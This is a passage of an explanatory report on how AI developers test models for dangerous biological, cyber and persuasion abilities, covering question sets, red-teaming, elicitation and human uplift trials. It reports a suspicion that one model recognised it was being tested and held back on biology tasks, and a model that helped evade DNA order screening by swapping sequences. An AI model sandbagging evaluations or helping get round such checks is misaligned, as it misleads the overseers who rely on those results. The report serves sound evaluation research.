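Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked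 to persuasion as accurate ones.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

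By OpenAI's criteria, these results show a strong ability but not a severe risk. The evidence is strongest for the "net new" criterion, because the AI outdid people who persuade for a living and could hold many more conversations at once. The experiments measured persuasion well, but OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a changed opinion about British policy is weak evidence of that potential. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest paths to harm, such as scams and influence campaigns that once needed many workers, but they do not trace any of these to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

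The fading also suggests that much of the harm might be reversible, unless people act while the effect lasts. A voter whose opinion shifts the day before an election can't take the vote back after the effect fades. Someone planning mass manipulation would also have to get people to talk to the model. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and it is hard to get 14 minutes of a stranger's attention elsewhere.

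This evidence better supports OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion than its decision to leave persuasion out of the research categories. The research categories are for abilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm, and persuasion seems to fit that description. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are. But the framework requires reviews of research categories to go to the group that advises on releases, and it doesn't require this for persuasion.

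### What the criteria can miss

A serious danger can fail the "measurable" criterion because nobody has built a test for it. Developers have some control over this, since they decide which tests to fund. But if a developer set a threshold that nobody could measure, it would never know when to act on it. OpenAI uses the research categories to develop the missing tests.

That helps only with dangers someone has already thought of. Mowshowitz objects that the new framework applies only to specific, named threats, whereas the 2023 version had a separate category for "unknown unknowns". According to the Forum, some developers look for new dangers by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts in other fields. But if a harm is sudden, studying released models may reveal it too late. Developers can list a danger before they know how to measure it well. Anthropic, for example,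 included novel biological and chemical weapons while calling the threat model inherently uncertain.

The "severe" criterion is hard to apply to harms that are small but numerous. Forty million frauds of $5,000 each would cost $200 billion, although none would be a catastrophe on its own. Whether fraud counts as severe therefore depends on whether the developer adds up the losses. Meta does, listing mass fraud among its catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI takes a similar approach to hacking, since one of its reasons for the High threshold is that automation could greatly increase the number of existing kinds of attack. The answer also depends on how high the bar is, since a $50 billion wave of fraud would meet the Forum's description of severe harm but not OpenAI's.

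Developers answer that other policies cover what these lists leave out. OpenAI says its wider safety work deals with many lesser harms, and that it set a high threshold for its list so that the worst risks would get the attention they deserve. Anthropic has a usage policy and separate teams that work on problems such as child safety and self-harm. This approach is reasonable for most fraud, because investigators can detect and stop it account by account without withholding a whole model.

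If a danger is not on the list, the developer makes no promise to act on it before releasing a model. The measures OpenAI names for persuasion, for example, govern how its models behave and what people may do with them, but none commits the company to delay a model because it has become too persuasive.

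## Testing what a model can do

Once a developer decides which dangers to assess, testers look for the abilities each threat model depends on. The cheapest method is to ask the AI model questions with known answers. Giving it a long task and the tools to do it costs more, and paying specialists to probe it for days costs more still.

Many of the cheaper tests are rule-out tests. Testers choose a task that any model with the dangerous ability could surely do, so if a model fails, it almost certainly lacks that ability. A model that passes may or may not have it.

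### Question sets

One widely used question set is the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang describes it as 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about the know-how needed for laboratory work. A computer marks the answers, so testers can give the same questions to every new model and track the scores over time. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, more than twice the human expert baseline of 0.221.

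A model that did badly on these questions, despite the testers' best efforts, would probably be a poor adviser on laboratory problems. The high score means that Opus 4.6 doesn't lack the knowledge to advise, but it is weaker evidence of whether a novice could put the advice into practice.

A model may also find the right answer by a shortcut, such as noticing that one option is worded differently from the rest. SecureBio therefore gave GPT-6.2 Astra both the original virology test and a newer version that makes shortcuts harder. The model scored about the same on both, so shortcuts probably explain little of its score. On other question sets, it did a little better than GPT-6 Astra on human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. An average across the sets would hide these differences, which matter if a threat model depends on one kind of knowledge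 more than another.

### Long tasks

Testers use multi-step tasks to see whether a model can keep a project going, use tools and recover from its own mistakes. The model works as an agent, receiving a goal and choosing the steps itself. Anthropic developed two such tasks in virology with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. They cover a whole process on paper, including workflow design and laboratory protocols. SecureBio asks agents to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent across these tools, in some cases beating the published results.

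A model's score can change a good deal with the number of attempts it is allowed. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a set of tasks where the model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. It completed 88.0 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 55.9 and 68.7 per cent respectively.

If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 55.9 per cent of the time would complete about 96 per cent of tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). GPT-5.6 Sol completed far fewer, presumably because it failed some tasks on nearly every attempt. A list of the tasks a model never completes can therefore show more about its limits than its average score does.

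### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint of the model completed them in 6 of 10.

A single success shows that a model can carry out the attack under these conditions. The improvement between April and May is less certain. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them by chance nearly one time in five.

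Failures are hard to interpret because small differences in reliability build up over a long chain. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent. To finish 3 attempts in 10, a model has to succeed at about 96.3 per cent of the steps, and to finish 6 in 10 it needs 98.4 per cent. A model that succeeded at 90 per cent would finish only 0.9³², or about 3 per cent, of its attempts, and would probably fail all ten. Testers who recorded only complete attacks couldn't then tell it apart from a model with no ability, even though a modest gain in reliability would let it complete some attacks. Counting the steps completed as well gives testers an earlier warning.

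The Institute cautions that its simulation is an easier target than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model can also retry in the simulation without consequence, whereas a company that notices a failed intrusion may block the route the attacker used.

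Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra on real software and found that it could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

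### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and follow up whatever looks promising, which testers can't do with a fixed set of questions. They usually report a judgement instead of a score. To assess risks from known biological weapons, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing Claude Opus 4, including a version that did not refuse. Anthropic reports that they saw a substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also found critical errors that would keep many attackers from succeeding.

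Specialists can judge whether the model's advice would work, so their finding that a model is dangerous is more alarming than a high score on a question set. A reassuring finding is harder to rely on, because other specialists might have asked better questions. Zhang notes that the results depend on who takes part and what resources they have. The results also go out of date. Anthropic gave no result from this exercise for Opus 4.6, and Opus 4's errors are weak evidence that a more capable model makes the same ones.

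*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes in detail OpenAI's description of another form of red-teaming, which it piloted on GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards and tried to draw out sensitive information about existing and novel biological threats. OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might when looking for ideas. The experts concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details because they could draw attention to harmful ideas.

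That conclusion is somewhat reassuring about novices, but less so about the attackers Anthropic has in mind for novel weapons, because a programme with its own scientists would ask much more precise questions.

In cybersecurity, experts can let the model attack real software. OpenAI says expert-led tests found that GPT-6 Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in a hardened browser, and could write attacks that gained extra privileges on a hardened operating system. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision that the model had reached the Critical threshold. That decision required fairly little inference, because the model had done much of what an attacker would want.

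### Getting a model's best performance

A poor result is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They can adjust the prompts, training and tools, and allow more reasoning time or more attempts. Zhang quotes several developers on how far testers should go. OpenAI aims "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", and Microsoft says testers should extrapolate to the resources that attackers would have.

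Access to a search engine can affect a model's score. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's result on a test of specialised biology from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent. The model had been able to search the web, while the models it was compared with had not.

Refusals can distort scores much more. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and refuses to answer the other 30. It scores 60 per cent if testers count refusals as wrong, 86 per cent if they leave them out, and 90 per cent if they count them as right. If the threshold is 80 per cent, the model falls below it only when refusals count as wrong.

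OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released to approved organisations in October 2026. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. Infobae reports both models' results on a test of biological risk knowledge, in which OpenAI used each model's most common answer from 32 attempts.

| Model | Questions refused | Score with refusals counted as wrong |
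|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

Because the weights are the same, the 15-point difference is much more likely to come from refusals than from knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. After this adjustment, the model exceeded the threshold on three of four tests.

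Testers therefore prefer versions that don't refuse. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological filters so that testers could probe dangerous abilities more deeply. A developer also needs to know what the model can do without the filters because attackers may get past them, and the developer may turn them off for trusted customers.

Safeguards seem to affect which questions a model will answer more than how well it answers them. SecureBio gave the virology test to four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that had different safeguards. All four scored between about 59 and 62 per cent on the questions they did not refuse.

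### When models pass the cheap tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, which OpenAI described as the most the test could measure. OpenAI worried that models might have seen older flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On that version, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choosing in 31.5 per cent of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5 per cent, according to Infobae. Some of GPT-6 Astra's original score may have come from memory, although the newer tasks may just be harder.

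Saturation is especially awkward for rule-out tests. Suppose testers begin with a 10 per cent chance that a model could seriously help someone make a weapon. A model with that ability would pass their test 99 per cent of the time, and a model without it 30 per cent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls below 0.2 per cent. If it passes, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27.

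Now suppose models improve at biology in general, so that even those without the dangerous ability pass 95 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the chance that a model has the ability only from 10 to 10.4 per cent, so it doesn't show that the risk is high. A failure would still be reassuring, but hardly any model fails, so the developer can no longer use the test to show that the risk is low.

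Anthropic was close to this position in February 2026. The table gives its biology test results for Claude Opus 4.6, except where another model is named. The thresholds for the virology tasks mark the level at which Anthropic wants stronger safeguards.

| Test | Bar or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Experts score 0.221 | 0.483 |
| Four sets of questions on biological research | Human baseline | Above it on all four |
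| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | 0.8 | 0.89 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, which beat Opus 4.6) |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts allowed | 0.8 | 0.912 |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' judgement | More risk in some parts, but critical errors (Claude Opus 4) |
| Controlled trial with human participants | A set level of uplift | Below it (Claude Opus 4) |

Anthropic's models had passed all the automated tests, so those tests no longer offered reassurance. The only remaining reassurance came from the two expensive methods, whose results were for an older model. Anthropic already applies the stronger safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves its expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards.

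Scores on the virology questions had also stopped distinguishing models that need strong protection from those that don't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.397, well above the experts, yet Anthropic thinks this model adds little catastrophic risk. Anthropic now reports scores on this test only to track the trend.

Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that same month that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but can't show it to be safe. This seems too pessimistic about weak models, since one that fails basic biology questions is unlikely to be much use to a would-be attacker. It describes the strongest models better. Anthropic warned that showing a model hasn't reached its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". But passing an easy test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. To show that, testers need tasks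 much closer to those an attacker would have to carry out.

### The new biological tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biological tests for the company's High threshold from those for Critical, and lists further assessments as informational. OpenAI's existing tests already varied widely in difficulty. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes questions about laboratory protocols as well as predictions of what proteins do. Turner picks out three less familiar tests from the newer card, all exploratory.

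In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. With so few results, however, luck could affect the score. If these were yes-or-no questions, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 9 per cent of the time.

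In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent and program methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and originality separately. It wants to measure scientific creativity because a creative model might open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.

Sequitur Research ran the longest task. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results. The task would take several weeks of real work. The model designed the experiment, operated the instruments, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, without help once the run started. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so even a very good result can't trigger stronger safeguards by itself. The simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, which makes it more relevant to an expert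 programme than to a lone novice.

The biological results were mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for a High rating and made a little progress on those for Critical, while Sequitur found large improvements. The results may differ because long tasks still leave room for improvement where easier tests do not. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz suspects, without direct proof, that it therefore held back on the biology tasks. OpenAI rated it High for biology, the same rating it gave GPT-6 Astra.

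### Proxy tasks and real ones

Testers can't ask a model to help them make a real biological weapon and then see whether it works. Instead, they can use a proxy task, which needs skills similar to those of the dangerous task. Sequitur's use of harmless organisms is an example. The lack of a direct test adds to Anthropic's doubt about how much its models would help real attackers.

A proxy can be easier than the real task because testers set a clear goal and supply equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It can also be harder if testers require original research where an attacker could follow a known method. Testers could correct for an error in one direction if they knew its size, but they would have to compare the proxy with the real task to find out.

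A model's help with a harmless task may still be dangerous. SecureBio tested whether an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help evade the checks on DNA orders. The model sometimes replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this substitution can reduce the direct risk, but warns that the same help could work for a hazardous one.

The gap is narrower in cybersecurity. During OpenAI's test of recent flaws, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown ways to escape a protective barrier in the Chrome browser, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. The testers therefore didn't need a proxy for the model's ability to find new flaws, but they still had to guess how it would perform against defenders who were watching for it.

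## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people, not only how much it knows. They recruit people who resemble the threat actor they are concerned about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can use both the internet and the model. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results without knowing which group produced them. Because assignment is random, a difference in scores too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the model.

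Developers rarely publish trials that measure how much a model helps people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven leading developers, and only Anthropic had a trial to report.

The first trials found no statistically significant improvement when people used language models. In 2023, the research organisation RAND compared plans for biological attacks that people had written with and without language models, and OpenAI then ran a similar experiment with GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both trials.

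### How the design affects the result

The same model can look very helpful or nearly useless, depending on whom the researchers recruit and what they ask them to do.

| Design choice | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Novices or experts | Novices have more to gain from a model but are worse at spotting its mistakes. Experts use it better but need it less. |
| A written plan or laboratory work | Participants can copy much of a plan from the model, so written tasks tend to show more uplift. Laboratory work also tests manual skill. |
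| Hours or months | A short deadline favours whoever finds information faster. With more time, the internet group can catch up, but the model group can also get better at using its model. |
| Safeguards on or off | With safeguards off, the trial measures what someone who got past them could do. |
| Training in how to use the model | Without it, a poor result may reflect the participants' inexperience more than the model's limits. |

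The difficulty of the task also matters. If nearly everyone in the internet group succeeds, the model can add little, and if hardly anyone succeeds in either group, there are too few successes to compare. Anthropic ran into the first problem in a 2024 trial described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude's help, and all did surprisingly well. Anthropic saw no uplift and took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think, but the procedures were simple and only eight people took part.

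In a small group, one unusual person can also move the average. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own employees, those who had access to the model averaged 57 per cent, and one of them scored 91 per cent. If there were nine people in that group, the other eight averaged about 53 per cent.

### Anthropic's planning trial

In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models by asking people to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors, had up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. (Anthropic's description doesn't mention whether the markers knew who had used a model.)

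| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so all three groups would have scored zero if the trial had counted only plans without one. The scores measure how much of a plan is right, and a plan that is 63 per cent right does not have a 63 per cent chance of working. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 brought people closer to a workable plan, but much weaker evidence about how many more of them would succeed.

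The ratio also depends on the marking scheme. Anthropic first put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1 times. When Deloitte updated its scheme, the model's figure fell to 1.53.

### The threshold of 2.8

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Its report on the Claude 4 trial attributes both numbers to its "threat analysis" without showing the calculation. It had explained slightly more when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying that the numbers were meant for a "real-world" trial and that its best estimates of how uplift in a test carries over to reality rely on a probabilistic model. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners but keeps some thresholds from the public because it considers them sensitive. The public therefore can't check whether the 2.8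 threshold should have been lower or higher.

Anthropic considers it conservative to apply the same number to a written trial, because a real attacker must also find materials, acquire practical skill and persist. But no model could have reached the upper number, 5 times, in this test, because the control group scored 25 per cent and even a perfect score would be an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach. If it means an average score of 80 per cent, the threshold Anthropic had registered for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it corresponds to 3.2 times the control score.

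Opus 4's uplift would have reached the lower number, 2.8, if the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, and with so few people a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic does not define ± in its account of the trial, so readers cannot work out the full margin of error. The symbol could refer to the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores varied, or to a 95 per cent margin of error for the average. It is unlikely to refer to the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. With nine people in a group, a standard error of 13 would imply a standard deviation of 39 points, and a group that averaged 25 could vary that much only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or 100.

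When one average is divided by another, their relative errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. For Opus 4, that gives

√[(13/63)² + (13/25)²] ≈ 0.56.

If ± is a 95 per cent margin, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.4 times (2.53 divided or multiplied by e^0.56). If it is the standard deviation and each group had nine members, the range narrows to about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges include the threshold of 2.8, so the trial couldn't establish whether Opus 4 was above or below it. Anthropic also judged the result too close to rule out the danger, and gave the model stronger safeguards as a precaution.

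Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the bar. The same calculation gives that model a range of 1.2 to 2.5 if ± is the standard deviation, and 0.9 to 3.0 if it is a 95 per cent margin. In the second case, the trial alone doesn't rule out that Sonnet 4 meets the bar either. But Deloitte's specialists also found that its help was not significant enough to increase harm.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

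*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which tested practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. The five tasks were modelled on the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

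Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out what to do and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 77 people could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

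Hong and colleagues took unusual care over blinding. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' work together before the assessors saw it, though participants knew whether they had a model. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began, and their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

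The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. But excluding those who dropped out weakens the random comparison, because having a model may have affected who stayed.

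The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to pool the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a more than twofold gain. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after they knew the trial's outcome.

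Participants' activity records help explain why so few finished. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

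### What 153 people can reveal

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that models don't help or that the trial was too small to detect the help they gave. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. A group of specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. The tasks were much harder than expected, and there were only nine successes in the whole trial.

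Suppose that the true rate without models is the observed 6.6 per cent and that models raise it to 22 per cent. The expected gap is then 15.4 percentage points. With 77 people in each group, luck gives the measured gap a standard error of

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 77] ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 points. By the usual two-sided standard, a gap has to exceed about 11 points to count as significant. The expected gap is about 0.8 standard errors above that, so a trial of this size would detect it roughly 78 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and is a little more sensitive. Depending on the exact test, models would have had to raise the success rate to between 20 and 22 per cent for the trial to detect the change reliably.

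The researchers' own calculation gave a similar result. They put the trial's power at 73 per cent if models tripled the odds of success, raising the success rate to about 17.5 per cent, but at only 36 per cent if models doubled the odds. The trial would therefore have missed a near-doubling of the success rate almost two times in three. To detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with 80 per cent power in a two-sided test, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group.

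The result still makes the threefold rise in the illustration unlikely, at least for these models and these novices. The 95 per cent range for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and 2.62 times the internet group's rate is about 17 per cent. One of the people who ran the trial reports in a METR post (2026) that the outcome surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave them a measured success rate for novices without AI, which they had previously disagreed about.

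### Why novices did better on a computer

In the same month, another trial reported a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The published summary gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

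This trial was less rigorous. Ten people without a scientific background did six of the eight sets, using a model for some tasks and not for others. That cancels out differences in ability, but it is not random assignment, and most of the evidence comes from only ten people. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer computing tasks, usually one each. Still, the effect was large, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets. On the virology questions that developers often use, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while experts scored 22.2 per cent.

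The two trials used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices' trouble spotting wrong answers is one reason for their result, but this can't explain the difference either, because the people in the computer trial were also novices.

A likelier explanation is that a model can write a whole answer by itself, whereas someone in a laboratory has to carry out its advice and can kill the cells even when deferring to it completely. In the computer trial, people often did worse than the model did alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices using models scored 25.3. The easiest way for the novices to do better would have been to trust the model more.

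A model's effect also depends on which steps it makes easier. People with models got started more often and grew cells better, but had no clear advantage in assembling DNA or producing the virus, where most attempts failed. This is what one would expect if the models helped mostly with steps other than those that limited success. If they had helped equally at every stage of the laboratory work, the gains would have multiplied, and the final success rate should have risen more than the rate for any single task.

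The model's measured advantage also depends on what resources the internet group has. In the computer trial, models gave no advantage on only one set of problems, a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58.2 per cent and the model group 53.4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that the model's usual advantage lies partly in finding such a paper. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for that task, so the result is weak evidence. In the laboratory trial, YouTube may also have reduced the model's advantage by letting the internet group watch techniques that are hard to describe in words.

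### Biologists with a 2026 model

Anthropic has since run written trials of newer models, this time with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. In one trial, the biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a difficult but already published virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

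| Group | People or runs | Average number of critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable.

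As the average number of failures falls, the chance of a protocol with none might rise quickly. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others, that chance would be about 0.03 per cent at an average of 6.6 failures, 0.7 per cent at 4.3 and 15 per cent at 1.8. Real failures aren't independent, since a careful biologist will avoid many of them at once, but the same pattern should hold roughly. Counting failures therefore gives an earlier warning than counting only complete successes, as with the 32-step network attack. Someone with a flawless protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic notes is hard for experts too.

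Groups this small make comparisons between models less reliable. Opus 4.6 appears to have been less helpful than the older Opus 4.5. The difference may be due only to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 group being able to spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

In a second trial, Anthropic asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to devise detailed plans for a catastrophic biological agent. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The trial had no comparison group working without a model, so it relied on the graders' opinion of how much the model had contributed.

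Because these trials take time, Anthropic ran both on an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one it released. Based on automated tests, it believes the two versions had comparable abilities. Neither trial involved novices or laboratory work, so they don't update Hong and colleagues' result.

### Volunteers and attackers

The people in these trials weren't trying to hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial, and forbade them to study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker would do both, and could work for much longer than the 156 hours the trial allowed. Attackers might also try harder to get the most from a model. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. It is unclear how much uploading one would have helped, since people who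 used the models more did no better.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than an attacker's would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, and they did not have to avoid detection. They also never had to combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were simplified. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

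Trials also measure effects on groups, while a threat model may depend on a few exceptional people. If a model helps most novices only a little but helps one in fifty a great deal, a trial with 77 people in each group would probably include only one or two who benefited greatly, and researchers couldn't tell them from people who would have succeeded anyway. METR also points out that the laboratory trial tested only whether novices could do work that was previously beyond them. To find out whether models help expert teams design something new, researchers would have to recruit such teams and decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before.

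### Results that arrive late

A developer typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the laboratory trial took four people more than a year to organise and run. METR counted four frontier models released during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. Hong and colleagues added new models as they appeared, but participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

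The delay matters more when a trial finds that a model gives no dangerous help, because a newer model may already have made that finding obsolete. A finding that a model does give dangerous help probably applies to later models too, since they are usually at least as capable.

METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. It sees the shortage of teams able to run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives as the cost of one well-known set of biology questions, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

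Under this plan, a developer would sometimes release a model months before the next trial showed whether it was dangerous. METR thinks that may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can strengthen the safeguards afterwards. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do that, so it would need the evidence before release.

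## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

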